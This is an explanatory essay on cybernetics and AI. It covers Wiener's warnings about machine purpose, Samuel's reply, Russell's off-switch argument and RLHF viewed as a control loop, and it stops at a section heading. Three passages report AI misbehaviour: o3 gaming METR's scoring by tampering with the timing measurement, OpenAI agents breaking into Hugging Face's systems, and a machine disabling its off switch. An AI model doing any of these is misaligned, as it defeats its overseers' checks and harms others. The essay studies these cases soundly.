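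However, the plan works only if the description is right and nothing disturbs the vehicle. If something pushes the vehicle back one square south after its third move, its next planned move, east, takes it into the wall. On an open floor, the feedback device would have corrected for the same push without a map. A vehicle that checks its position after every move and makes a new plan when necessary combines the two methods.

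Symbolic programs kept the idea of reducing the gap between a present state and a goal. The General Problem Solver, which Simon wrote with Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw, listed the differences between them and looked for an operation that would remove one. Unlike a thermostat, it compared symbolic descriptions, and it could go back and try something else when an operation did not help. These descriptions supplied the internal structure that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had left out in 1943.

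### Why cybernetics declined

Explanations of the decline of cybernetics are hard to compare because they concern different events. The Macy conferences ended in 1953. The Ratio Club, where British cyberneticians met over dinner, held nine meetings from 1953 to 1955 and a last reunion in 1958. Research on neural networks and self-organising machines continued into the 1960s, and Heinz von Foerster's Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois, where Ashby worked, stayed open until the 1970s.

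#### Competition for money

In a 2010 article, Peter Cariani blamed the supporters of symbolic AI for the decline of cybernetics. *Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Self-Selected Data* (Rodemann and Bailie, 2025) quotes his claim that by the mid-1960s this group controlled the national funding channels and "ruthlessly defunded cybernetics research". This explains the decline only if AI researchers had privileged access to money and used it against cybernetics, and if the loss of money ended the work.

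There is good evidence that AI researchers had privileged access to funding. In his review, McCarthy credited AI's good fortune to the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), and especially to Licklider, who ran its computing office. He thought AI would have grown much more slowly if its founders had needed to persuade the physicists, biologists and engineers on ordinary advisory committees. But he also said that ARPA had new money, so AI could have grown without taking any from cybernetics. Licklider himself had spoken at a Macy conference and borrowed from Wiener's work, so he is unlikely to have been hostile to cybernetics.

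Malapi-Nelson points out that cybernetics had largely dissolved by the mid-1950s, too early for this competition for money to have ended it. He adds that the Ratio Club, the British group, never had official government funding and its members pursued cybernetics mostly in their spare time, so a loss of grants cannot explain its end.

Cariani's claim fits neural networks better. In a citation study described in Communications of the ACM, work on such networks was more prominent than symbolic work until the early 1960s but much less cited in the 1970s and 1980s. However, citation counts cannot show whether researchers lost their grants or lost confidence in the method, especially after Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book in 1969 on the limits of simple networks. Grant files could help settle this. Rejections of proposals that AI researchers had refereed would support Cariani. Steady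 budgets would count against him, as would cuts made before AI researchers had any influence. McCarthy complained that historians neglected such records.

#### Wiener's break with McCulloch

In 1951 Wiener ended his friendship with McCulloch, Pitts and Pitts's friend Jerome Lettvin. Pitts and Lettvin had sent him a joking letter about their new laboratory at MIT, and he replied by telegram that he was cutting all connection with their projects. According to Lettvin, Rosenblueth told him ten years later that Wiener had broken with them because his wife, Margaret, had told him that young men in McCulloch's circle had seduced the couple's daughter. Lettvin believed she had invented the story to separate Wiener from the group.

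Malapi-Nelson takes this account from Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman's 2005 biography of Wiener. The telegram is strong evidence of the break, but the biographers' explanation for it relies on people's memories of a private conversation decades earlier. After the break, Pitts burned his unfinished doctoral work on three-dimensional neural networks and withdrew from his colleagues. Oliver Selfridge, a younger member of the group, thought cybernetics had suffered badly because its inventor no longer spoke to the people working on it.

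The quarrel helps to explain why MIT did not become a lasting centre of cybernetics, but not why von Neumann also stopped attending the Macy conferences or why the Ratio Club faded in London. Work on the subject continued even at MIT, where McCulloch carried on his research.

#### A field without boundaries

The historian Ronald Kline, in *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015), emphasises how many different things cybernetics came to mean. The Macy transcripts suggest that this was a problem, since they show Gregory Bateson often lost in technical discussions. Some natural scientists thought that a common language for so many fields would be too vague to be useful, and the biologist Max Delbrück attended one Macy conference and refused to return. Wiener's own doubts about applying his methods to society also suggest that the breadth of cybernetics was a problem.

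Cybernetics' lack of departments and students explains more about its separation from artificial intelligence than its range of topics does. Computer science also began as a mixture of subjects, and its first teachers came from mathematics, electrical engineering and other departments. But universities gave computer scientists their own departments, degrees and the expensive machines they all needed. AI researchers founded laboratories at MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University, where they could train successors. American cybernetics had a conference series that depended on a charity, and later a small laboratory in Illinois. If a cybernetics programme had these advantages and still broke up over its range of topics, that would be evidence that the range of topics mattered more.

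#### A failure of the theory

Malapi-Nelson attributes the split to the ideas themselves. He thinks cybernetics was distinctive because it tried to understand living things by building physical machines that behaved like them. Ashby's Homeostat recovered its balance, but it had few variables. Ashby then built a more complicated machine, DAMS, watched it for two years without seeing it settle into any useful pattern, and recorded his growing discouragement in his diary. Von Neumann could not solve the practical problems of a self-reproducing machine made of floating parts, so he moved the problem to an abstract grid of cells. In Malapi-Nelson's view, both men gave up the method that had made cybernetics distinctive.

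Ashby's diary and von Neumann's writings are good evidence that the two men changed direction, but weaker evidence that the change ended the field, because nothing in them shows that other members left for this reason. It is also doubtful that cybernetics required physical models. McCulloch dated its birth from Bigelow's insight that the means of carrying information did not matter, and by that standard an abstract grid counts as a machine. Malapi-Nelson recognises this insight but thinks it undermined cybernetics from within, since nobody needs to build a machine if its material is irrelevant. Yet people kept building such machines, including Frank Rosenblatt, who in the late 1950s built the Mark I Perceptron, a learning machine with hundreds of artificial neurons.

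### What continued under other names

Most of the research continued after the name "cybernetics" fell out of use. According to Allen Newell, who worked with Simon, researchers who studied continuous systems went to electrical engineering departments and AI researchers went to computer science. The engineers developed control theory. In 1960 Rudolf Kalman took up Wiener's problem of separating a signal from noise and found a way to update the estimate of the signal with each new reading, even when their statistics change over time.

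Rosenblatt's Perceptron used a version of the McCulloch and Pitts neuron whose connections changed during learning. Modern neural networks still consist of units that add up weighted inputs, though their outputs are usually graded instead of all-or-nothing.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take, has roots in the psychology of trial and error and the theory of optimal control. In 1983 Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson published an influential early paper on the subject in the engineering journal *IEEE Transactions on Systems, Man, and Cybernetics*. Their program learned to balance a pole on a moving cart when the only information it received about its performance was a signal that it had failed.

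In psychology, George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram proposed in *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960) that the basic unit of behaviour is a feedback loop. A person hammering a nail, for example, checks whether it is flush, strikes it if it is not, and repeats until it is. The book arranges these loops into larger plans, drawing on both Wiener's feedback and the programs of Newell and Simon.

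The name "cybernetics" survived in biology. The journal *Biological Cybernetics* still publishes mathematical work on nervous systems, and the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics opened in Tübingen in 1968. Bernhard Schölkopf later led a machine learning department at the institute.

### Has cybernetics returned in machine learning?

The statistician and computer scientist Michael Jordan argued in 2018 that Wiener's programme had come to dominate under McCarthy's term, "artificial intelligence". *On AI vs/as cybernetics* reproduces the passage, in which he associated Wiener with statistics, pattern recognition, information theory and control, and McCarthy with logic. In *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026) suggest calling the present period a "Renaissance of Cybernetics". They argue that today's systems recognise, predict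 and learn from rewards, as animals do, whereas the Dartmouth group wanted machines capable of abstraction and logical deduction.

This comparison describes the methods more accurately than the goals. Language was the first goal on the Dartmouth list, and Buchanan and colleagues' textbook has a section on generating it. Researchers have pursued this goal with neural networks, which the Dartmouth proposal also included. Researchers also still use symbolic search. AlphaGo, which defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined neural networks with a search through possible moves.

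Buchanan and colleagues also reverse some of the lines of influence. They write that Wiener's cybernetics programme inspired McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 paper, but the name "cybernetics" dates from 1947 and Wiener's book from 1948. McCulloch did hear Rosenblueth present the feedback idea in 1942, but had already been thinking about the logic of the mind for years. They also present von Neumann's game theory as formalising one of Wiener's questions, but von Neumann had proved its central theorem in 1928, and Wiener criticised the theory.

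Language models resemble Wiener's method for forecasting an aircraft's position, even if they did not develop from it. Buchanan and colleagues begin their mathematics with sequences in which each value depends on several earlier ones. If that dependence is a weighted sum, it has the same form as Wiener's forecast. A language model also predicts the next item from earlier ones, but its calculation is nonlinear and far more complicated. Buchanan and colleagues acknowledge that Wiener saw the importance of nonlinearity but had no effective way to handle it.

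Wiener's filter and a language model both make predictions, but the filter used no feedback. A language model gets feedback mainly during training, when a program compares the model's prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the model to reduce the error. After training, a wrong prediction no longer changes the model unless someone trains it again. Training on human judgments adds another feedback loop.

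Rodemann and Bailie base their claim of a revival on a more specific kind of feedback, in which a model affects the data it will later learn from. A traffic forecast can turn out wrong because it leads drivers to avoid the road predicted to be busy. In self-training, a model labels new examples, adds those it is most confident about to its training data, and learns from the enlarged set.

Their analysis resembles the earlier thermostat calculation. Suppose that the first round of self-training shifts the data by 1 unit and that each later shift is at most *L* times the one before. The total shift after *T* rounds is then at most:

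1 + *L* + *L*² + … + *L*ᵀ⁻¹

With *L* = 0.5, the total can never exceed 2 units. With *L* = 1.5, the limit after ten rounds is about 113 units, too high to be a useful guarantee. A thermostat compares the room with a chosen temperature, but a self-training model has no such independent check on its labels. If it confidently mislabels an example, the mistake becomes part of its training data. This feedback differs from the negative feedback that Wiener and his colleagues used to explain purpose.

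Rodemann and Bailie's history needs some care, since they date the Macy conferences from 1941 to 1960, but they identify a personal link between cybernetics and machine learning. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who founded much of the theory of how well a model will perform on new data, were students of Alexander Lerner, a leading Soviet cybernetician. The statistics section of the Soviet Academy's proceedings rejected their 1968 paper before the control section published it. Yet their theory assumes that the data come from a fixed source that the model does not affect, so it leaves out the feedback that Rodemann and Bailie want to restore.

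## Wiener's argument about the purpose given to a machine, and Samuel's reply

People choose the goals of thermostats and torpedoes, but Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow did not discuss in 1943 how anyone should choose them. Wiener took up the question in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, and *Science* published a version the following May. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) attacked the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in. Many people inferred from this belief that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing. Wiener's main counterexample was a program that played checkers.

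### The program that beat its author

Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote the program. In a 1959 paper, he reported that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours of play to beat the person who had programmed it. He gave it the rules, "a sense of direction" and a list of features that might matter in a position. The list was incomplete and partly redundant, and he did not specify how much each feature should count, or even whether it was good or bad.

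Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc.*, a short book of 1964, explained how such a program learns. It scores every legal move by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results, and it plays the move with the highest score. Between games it goes through the record of past play and scores the weights themselves, favouring those that go with winning. In Wiener's example, the weights for command of the board, mobility and number of pieces might change from 9, 4 and 4 to 10, 3 and 2. Suppose that two possible moves have these features:

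| | Command | Mobility | Pieces | Score with 9, 4, 4 | Score with 10, 3, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 2 | 3 | 1 | 34 | 31 |
| Move B | 3 | 1 | 0 | 31 | 33 |

After the change, the program plays B instead of A, although nobody instructed it to. The programmer did supply the list of features and the method of adjusting the weights, and the goal of winning stayed the same.

Wiener concluded in 1960 that programs like Samuel's escape the completely effective control of their makers. The evidence supports a weaker claim, because Samuel could not predict his program's moves but could stop it whenever he liked.

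How well the program played is also unclear. Wiener wrote that Samuel was no expert and could beat it again after some instruction and practice. But Burck (1964) reported in *Will the computer outwit man?*, in *Fortune* magazine, that it consistently beat Samuel. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, the program never lived up to its publicity, and its fame left the false impression that checkers was a solved game. Wiener's argument requires only that the program won for a time with play its author had not foreseen, and nothing in these accounts contradicts that.

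### The argument in steps

Wiener moved back and forth between games, war and fairy tales, but his argument can be set out in order:

1. A machine that learns can outdo its designer and find strategies that he did not foresee.
2. Machines act faster than people can understand them. People may be able to understand any machine sooner or later, but perhaps only long after it has finished its task.
3. Human control is itself a feedback process. To stop a machine in time, a person needs the means to stop it and also the information that something is going wrong.
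4. If a machine handles its data at a pace people cannot match, that information may reach them too late. This follows from premises 2 and 3.
5. When two very different agents work together and the communication between them about their purpose is incomplete, the results will be unsatisfactory.
6. Therefore, if people use a machine that they cannot effectively interrupt once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

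Wiener supported the third premise with a medical example. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles and motor nerves, but he cannot stand up because he gets no signals from his muscles and tendons about his position. Wiener thought this lack of feedback could disable a person as badly as paralysis. A driver has a similar problem when his car hits a wall before he can react to seeing it.

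The argument depends less on its first premise than the premise's position suggests, because a machine that learns nothing can also keep pursuing the wrong purpose. But learning makes the danger harder to spot in advance. The designer of a fixed program can read its strategy before switching the machine on, whereas Wiener thought that programmers of learning machines would lose track of many of the steps the machine took to reach its conclusions.

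### Whether the conclusion needs both conditions

The argument combines an incompletely communicated purpose (premise 5) with late intervention (premise 4). Wiener illustrates both with a bottle factory. The owner programs it for maximum productivity and finds out six months too late that he should have stopped production, when the unsaleable bottles may already have bankrupted him.

Suppose that the factory can make 10,000 bottles a day at 6 cents each, and that the owner can sell 5,000 a day at 10 cents. At full output he spends $600 a day and earns $500, so he loses $100. If the factory made only what he could sell, he would gain $200 a day. His position when he first checks the accounts depends on the instruction and on the delay:

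| Instruction | First check after 7 days | First check after 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| Make as many bottles as possible | −$700 | −$18,000 |
| Make as many as will sell | +$1,400 | +$36,000 |

A large loss requires both a wrong instruction and late intervention. Premise 5 alone supports only the claim that the results will be unsatisfactory. Late intervention can make them disastrous, so Wiener made it a condition of his conclusion.

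The two conditions are matters of degree, and they trade off against each other. With the same sales, a factory that made ten times as many bottles would lose $5,500 a day and reach the same $18,000 loss in less than four days. A faster machine therefore needs either a more accurate purpose or more frequent checks.

Wiener also treated two reasons why intervention may fail as one when he wrote of action that is "fast and irrevocable". A computer can play a game of checkers in seconds, but the players can start again. An irrevocable action cannot be corrected even if it is slow. A machine given exactly the right purpose can still have an ordinary fault, so people may need to interrupt it too.

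A mismatch of speeds can also arise when the process is slower than the person. Wiener described the development of science as a control process so slow that fifty years of it are like a day in a person's life. An individual scientist therefore sees too little of it to be sure that his work serves the ends he cares about.

### The war game, the wishes and the slave

Wiener thought learning machines might well end up deciding when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity. The machine would have to learn from war games, and the rules for winning a game may differ from what a country wants. If a game awards one point for each enemy city destroyed and deducts one for each city lost, destroying ten cities and losing nine scores 1. Keeping the peace scores 0, so a program that maximises points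 will choose the war.

This example meets both conditions more fully than the others, since the score leaves out most of what matters and nobody can call back a missile. Its factual basis is weak, however, because Wiener only suspected that the United States and Russia were toying with such machines. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, he wrote that he knew of nothing to contradict that assumption.

In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a father uses a talisman to wish for £200. His son is then killed at work in a factory, and the company sends the parents £200. Wiener took the moral to be that magic grants wishes literally, and he expected automation to work the same way. But in the story a holy man had enchanted the paw to show the folly of defying fate. A talisman that only granted wishes literally could have supplied the money without killing anyone. A machine can do similar damage without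 malice if a harmful method happens to score best.

The tale of the sorcerer's apprentice fits the argument better. The boy orders a broom to fetch water, and it keeps fetching after the tub is full. He can see the water rising but can't stop the broom because he has forgotten the words. The factory owner could have stopped his machines at any time, but he needed better reports to know that he should.

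Wiener also compared machines to slaves. A slaveholder wants a slave to be both intelligent enough to help him and completely obedient, but Wiener held that the two do not go together. He imagined a Greek philosopher who was enslaved by a less intelligent Roman but in practice directed him. Wiener wrote that as machines became more capable, they would come closer to dominating people, as the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler had predicted.

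The bottle factory is dangerous because it does exactly what its owner told it to do, whereas a clever slave is dangerous to his master because he has wishes of his own. Wiener gave no reason to think that a machine would have wishes. The six-step argument doesn't assume that it would, so the argument can hold even if the comparison with slavery fails.

### Earlier and later versions

Wiener had used stories about wishes for more than a decade. According to Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, *The New York Times* asked him in 1949 for an article on the coming machine age and rejected two drafts. In the second, he cited fables of genies in bottles and predicted that machines would do what people asked, whether or not they should have asked for it. Pessimists Archive also quotes a warning about a war won on points as if it came from this draft, but the wording is almost identical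 to that in the 1960 paper, so the two texts have probably been mixed up.

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener wrote that a decision-making machine that could not learn would be completely literal-minded, while one that could learn would not necessarily decide as people would have. In *God and Golem, Inc.* he expected learning machines to be literal-minded as well. Samuel's program shows how a learning machine can fit both descriptions, because it changed its strategy freely but its only goal was to win.

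In the 1964 book, Wiener also argued that people usually get what they want by comparing their progress with their expectations along the way. The feedback "goes through us", as he put it, and we can turn back. The danger increases when a designer builds the feedback into a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished. Wiener said he would hate to ride on the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle he could use to take over.

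He did not think that safety devices could replace this kind of control. An engineer can design a pump to empty itself instead of exploding when it fails, but such a device works only against a danger the engineer has already recognised. A purpose is hard to specify completely in advance for the same reason. The designer has to foresee every step, while a person acting for himself can look a short way ahead and deal with new difficulties as they arise.

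Wiener recommended a human critic for tasks without a clear rule for success, such as translation. One possible test is to have one machine translate an English text into Danish, have an independent machine translate it back, and compare the result with the original. Wiener called this test necessary but not sufficient. Two machines that left every word unchanged would pass it. He preferred to have an expert translator teach the machine through exercises, as a schoolteacher does. In 1960 he had urged people to be sure of the purpose before they started the machine, but this later advice lets them correct it as they go.

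Wiener put much of the blame on people. He thought some welcomed machines as a way to escape responsibility for a dangerous decision. When *U.S. News & World Report* asked him in February 1964 whether computers might get the upper hand, he said the danger was real and was essentially one of intellectual laziness.

### Samuel's reply

Samuel replied in *Science* in September 1960. He accepted that machines can exceed some of their designers' limits and can be dangerous, as a car is, but he thought Wiener meant much more. In the central passage, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie, it does not work by magic", and that it has no will. He argued that, apart from rare malfunctions, nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in. Any intentions it seems to have are those its programmer specified in advance, or subsidiary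 ones derived from them by rules the programmer also specified. In Samuel's view, anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people's actions are as mechanical as a machine's.

Wiener might have accepted the last alternative, since he and Rosenblueth had told Richard Taylor in 1950 that people, as objects of scientific study, do not differ from machines. But he did not have to accept it. Samuel's claims affect some steps of the argument much more than others, and his own program shows how.

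On the first premise, the two men disagreed about originality. Samuel's 1959 results had already established that the program could outplay him. He can say that nothing came out that he had not put in only if he counts the final weights as something he put in, although he had deliberately left them unspecified. That reading is possible, since the weights followed from the program and the games it played. But then what Samuel put in includes strategies he did not foresee, which is all Wiener's premise requires.

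Samuel came close to conceding the second premise. Burck reports that Samuel attributed the program's victories to its memory, accuracy and speed, which let it complete in a few seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. A person therefore can't check that analysis before the program makes its next move.

Samuel's reply also does not refute the premise about incomplete communication. Samuel said that the machine's apparent intentions are the programmer's, "as specified in advance", but Wiener worried that people specify something other than what they intend. The bottle factory meets all of Samuel's requirements, since it has no will, works without magic, and does only what its programmer specified, yet it can still ruin its owner.

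Samuel's reply is effective against the comparison with slavery and against any suggestion that the checkers program had slipped out of his control. It does not address the conclusion in step 6, which is about people's instructions and their ability to interrupt a machine.

### Samuel's later comments

Samuel remained critical of Wiener. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nearly twenty years later, the mathematician P. R. Masani asked him to comment on Wiener's earlier article "The Future of Automatic Machinery". Samuel (1981) praised it as level-headed and contrasted it with the 1960 paper, in which he saw an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. He thought events had shown that Wiener's fears were largely unjustified.

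In his earlier article, Wiener had written that machines have no independent will and threaten people only as the embodiment of human stupidity and shortcomings. Samuel called this conclusion still valid, and it is nearly what Wiener argued in 1960, if one leaves out what he said about the slave and Butler. In another draft of his comments, Samuel complained that Wiener's followers were "flaying the computer for man's failings". By then the quarrel was largely about whom to blame and how likely a disaster was. The lack of a disaster by 1981 is some evidence about likelihood, but it hardly tests Wiener's warning about machines that people cannot interrupt, unless such machines were already in charge of something important.

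Burck had offered a different reassurance in 1964. He was responding to a recent article in *Science* in which David Johnson and Arthur Kobler warned that military computers would react too quickly for the people nominally in charge to exercise any judgement. Burck replied that such warnings were evidence that people would take care, and that competitors would soon punish a company that left its decisions to a computer. But competition between companies offers no protection against a mistaken nuclear launch.

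In his 1960 reply, Samuel did recognise networks of artificial neurons as a possible exception. He allowed that such networks, trained somewhat as a child is taught, might behave unpredictably and so be dangerous, but those of the time were far too small to matter. He told Burck that reproducing the brain's connections was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. He also expected people's control over such a machine to grow with their understanding of it. Neither point applies well to current neural networks, because their builders do not copy the brain's wiring and can train a network to do a task without understanding how the network does it.

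### How later writers used the passage

The computer scientist Stuart Russell did much to bring Wiener's conclusion to present-day readers. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he quotes Wiener's sentence about the purpose put into the machine and bases a criticism of his own field on it. Researchers usually build a machine to pursue a fixed objective, and he thinks the objective will almost always leave out something people care about. He compares this to the myth of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat.

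Russell keeps Wiener's condition that people cannot interfere effectively, but he omits the explanation that the machine acts too fast and irrevocably for them to have the necessary information. He argues instead that they may fail because a machine told to fetch coffee cannot fetch it if someone switches it off, so a sufficiently capable machine has a reason to prevent that, perhaps by disabling the switch. Staying switched on would be a "subsidiary intention" in Samuel's own sense, derived from the order to fetch coffee, so it does not require the kind of will that Samuel denied machines have.

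Russell's remedy is to leave the machine uncertain about what people want. He and his colleagues Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel analysed a simple case in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Suppose a machine calculates that an action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 30% chance of being worth −10. It can act at once, or it can first let the user stop it:

- Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average.
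- If the user stops the action whenever it would be harmful, waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

The machine does better by waiting. If it were certain that the action was worth 10, it would gain nothing by waiting and would lose something whenever the user stopped it by mistake. The calculation also assumes that the user can recognise a harmful action in time. If he cannot, and approves everything, waiting is worth only 4, and Wiener's point about speed applies again.

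Others have read Wiener mainly as a prophet. Pessimists Archive quotes his remarks on the slave and on Butler, omits the sentence about purpose, and concludes that his prophecies did not come true. That is a fair comment on the prediction that machines would dominate people, but it does not address his conditional argument about the purpose given to a machine.

### A case from 2025

In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, described a series of cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, from tests in which it gave AI models automatically scored programming tasks. In one case, OpenAI's o3 model was asked to make a piece of software run faster. Instead, it retrieved an answer that the scoring program had already worked out and interfered with how that program measured time. METR found such behaviour in about 30% of o3's attempts at one set of research tasks but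 in fewer than 1% of its attempts at a broader set.

Wiener predicted this kind of result. METR wanted faster software, the score measured something slightly different, and the model found a strategy that METR had not intended. But "incomplete communication" does not quite explain what happened. When METR later asked o3 whether the user wanted this kind of solution, it answered no. That answer does not prove that the same information was guiding the model while it worked, but it suggests that a model can represent a person's purpose correctly and still act on the score. This possibility did not arise with a checkers program or a bottle factory.

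Samuel was right that nobody needs to credit such a system with a will, because training models to achieve high scores plausibly explains what o3 did. His stronger claim, that a machine cannot do such things until someone has instructed it how to proceed, does not fit this case, because nobody at METR or OpenAI had to specify this method of cheating. However, a large trained network is the kind of machine for which Samuel had made an exception.

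Wiener's second condition did not hold in METR's 2025 tests, because the attempts ran in a test environment and METR could examine them afterwards and reject the false scores. A wrong measure led only to a worthless result, much as the factory owner who checks after a week loses only $700. The harm went further in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face.

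## Training from human feedback as a control loop

In 1964 Wiener recommended a human critic for tasks that have no clear rule for success. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns this advice into a training method. People compare a machine's outputs and pick the better one, a program infers from their choices how to score any output, and training adjusts the machine to produce outputs that score well.

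*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presented the method as a way to communicate goals that people can recognise but cannot easily define or demonstrate. In one experiment, a person taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by watching pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and choosing the better clip in each pair. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright. This method eases the problem of incomplete communication that Wiener described, because nobody has to define a backflip in advance, though the machine still learns only what the person's choices reveal.

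### From choices to scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to GPT-3, an OpenAI model that had learned to predict the next word of internet text. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and the researchers first trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

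The researchers fitted a reward model to these comparisons. It takes a prompt and an answer and gives a score, *r*. The scores of two answers, A and B, predict how likely a person is to prefer A:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*A − *r*B)))

If two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts that people will choose each one 50% of the time. If A scores 1 point more than B, it predicts that they will choose A 73% of the time, and if the gap is 2 points, 88%. The fitting program uses the same formula to find scores from people's choices. If people choose A over B in 73 of 100 comparisons, a gap of 1 point makes those choices most probable, so the program moves the two scores towards that gap.

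This formula depends only on the difference between scores. Scores of 1 and 0 predict the same choices as scores of 101 and 100, so no fixed score can serve as the threshold for "good enough".

People's choices are also noisy. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on different groups of contractors and found that the models predicted the choices of contractors whose data they were trained on 72% of the time, and those of other contractors 70% of the time.

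The contractors' rankings contain little information. A ranking of nine answers without ties picks one of 362,880 possible orders, so it carries at most 18.5 bits. Even if every prompt had nine answers, 33,000 rankings would carry at most about 76 kilobytes. This is enough to guide a model only because the model has already learned a great deal from other text, much as Wiener's trained musician hears more in a concert than an untrained listener does.

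### Training against the score

In the last stage, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. Leaving out a term that preserves the model's other abilities, training tries to maximise the average of:

*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* ln(π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*))

Here *x* is the prompt and *y* the answer. The model in training gives that answer with probability π(*y*|*x*), and the starting model with probability π₀(*y*|*x*). The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point. It is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. The number *β* sets how strongly drift is penalized.

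Suppose the starting model gives answer A 20% of the time and answer B 80% of the time, and A scores 1 point more. The best model under this objective multiplies each starting probability by exp(*r*/*β*) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The share of A rises to 29% with *β* = 2, 40% with *β* = 1, 65% with *β* = 0.5, and more than 99.9% with *β* = 0.1. A real model has too many possible answers for this calculation, so PPO approaches the result in small steps.

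*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, explains that the penalty keeps the model near the kinds of answers the reward model was trained on. Without it, training can settle on a narrow set of answers that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them.

OpenAI's contractors preferred the answers of a model trained with this method to those of the original GPT-3, even though the trained model had 1.3 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. Contractors who had supplied no training data had similar preferences.

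### The parts of the loop

In a survey of control theory and language models, Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, state that RLHF "acts as a control loop". They call the model the system, human feedback the signal and reinforcement learning the controller. RLHF does have the three functions that *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), building on Ashby, requires of such a loop: sensing, decision-making and intervention. Its parts correspond to those of a thermostat as follows:

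| Part | Thermostat | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Chosen temperature | Answers that people would prefer |
| Sensor | Thermometer | Reward model |
| Comparison | Reading against chosen temperature | Score against the score expected for that prompt |
| Controller | Switch | Training algorithm |
| Controlled system | Room and heating | Language model |

The match is weakest in the third row. A thermostat stops acting when the reading reaches the chosen temperature. PPO compares an answer's score with the expected score, so it favours answers that are better than the model's usual ones. As the model improves, the expected score rises too, so there is no fixed score at which the adjustments stop. In this respect, RLHF is more like Wiener's bottle factory, which is programmed to make as many bottles as possible, than a thermostat. The starting model is the only fixed reference point, and the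 penalty discourages the model from moving away from it but does not prevent it.

Nosrati and colleagues also blur the role of people when they call human feedback the signal. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that people give their judgments before this stage and the reward model then takes their place. In control terms, people help calibrate the reward model, which is the sensor, but they don't read it while the loop is running. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, used about 31,000 prompts for the last stage, with no human labels.

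Like any control loop, this one depends on the direction of its signal. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a programming mistake that reversed the sign of the reward, much as crossed wires in a thermostat would make it heat a room that was already too warm. The mistake also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model kept writing natural language while training drove it towards "maximally bad output".

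### Whether this is the feedback of 1943

The feedback that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow described in 1943 corrects a movement while it is under way, as in their example of a target-seeking torpedo. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score arrives after the answer is finished and affects only later answers. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the standard method also takes its prompts from a fixed collection, so one answer does not determine the next prompt.

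The loop closes more slowly, over successive updates to the model. Each update changes the answers the model writes, and the scores of those answers determine the next update. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore describes PPO as a feedback loop whose steps are the updates. Wiener's last proposal for the anti-aircraft predictor was to correct each forecast using the error of an earlier one, which makes it a closer precedent than the torpedo.

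"Feedback" here also has its everyday meaning of an opinion about someone's work. A contractor reports preferring answer A to answer B, but not how far either is from a goal or what would improve it. These opinions become feedback in the engineering sense only after the reward model turns many of them into a quantity that a machine can use.

Another difference is that a torpedo's builders fix its goal, whereas RLHF has to infer one. Christiano and colleagues continued this inference throughout training. While the robot practised, people compared its latest clips and the reward model learned from their choices. When the researchers instead gathered all the comparisons at the start, a program playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it played endless rallies. The reward model had not learned enough about good play from the early clips.

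Ouyang and colleagues noted that they could repeat the cycle by comparing the newest model's answers, but most of their comparisons used answers from models that had only been trained to imitate the contractors. Nosrati and colleagues' description fits Christiano's arrangement well, but it fits a single round of RLHF only in part, because developers infer a goal once and then train the model to pursue it without asking anyone whether it is still right.

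It also matters whose goal the loop serves. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their method aligned the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves. The contractors had not written most of the prompts and had to guess what the customers wanted, so a customer's purpose could get lost before the reward model was trained.

### When training ends

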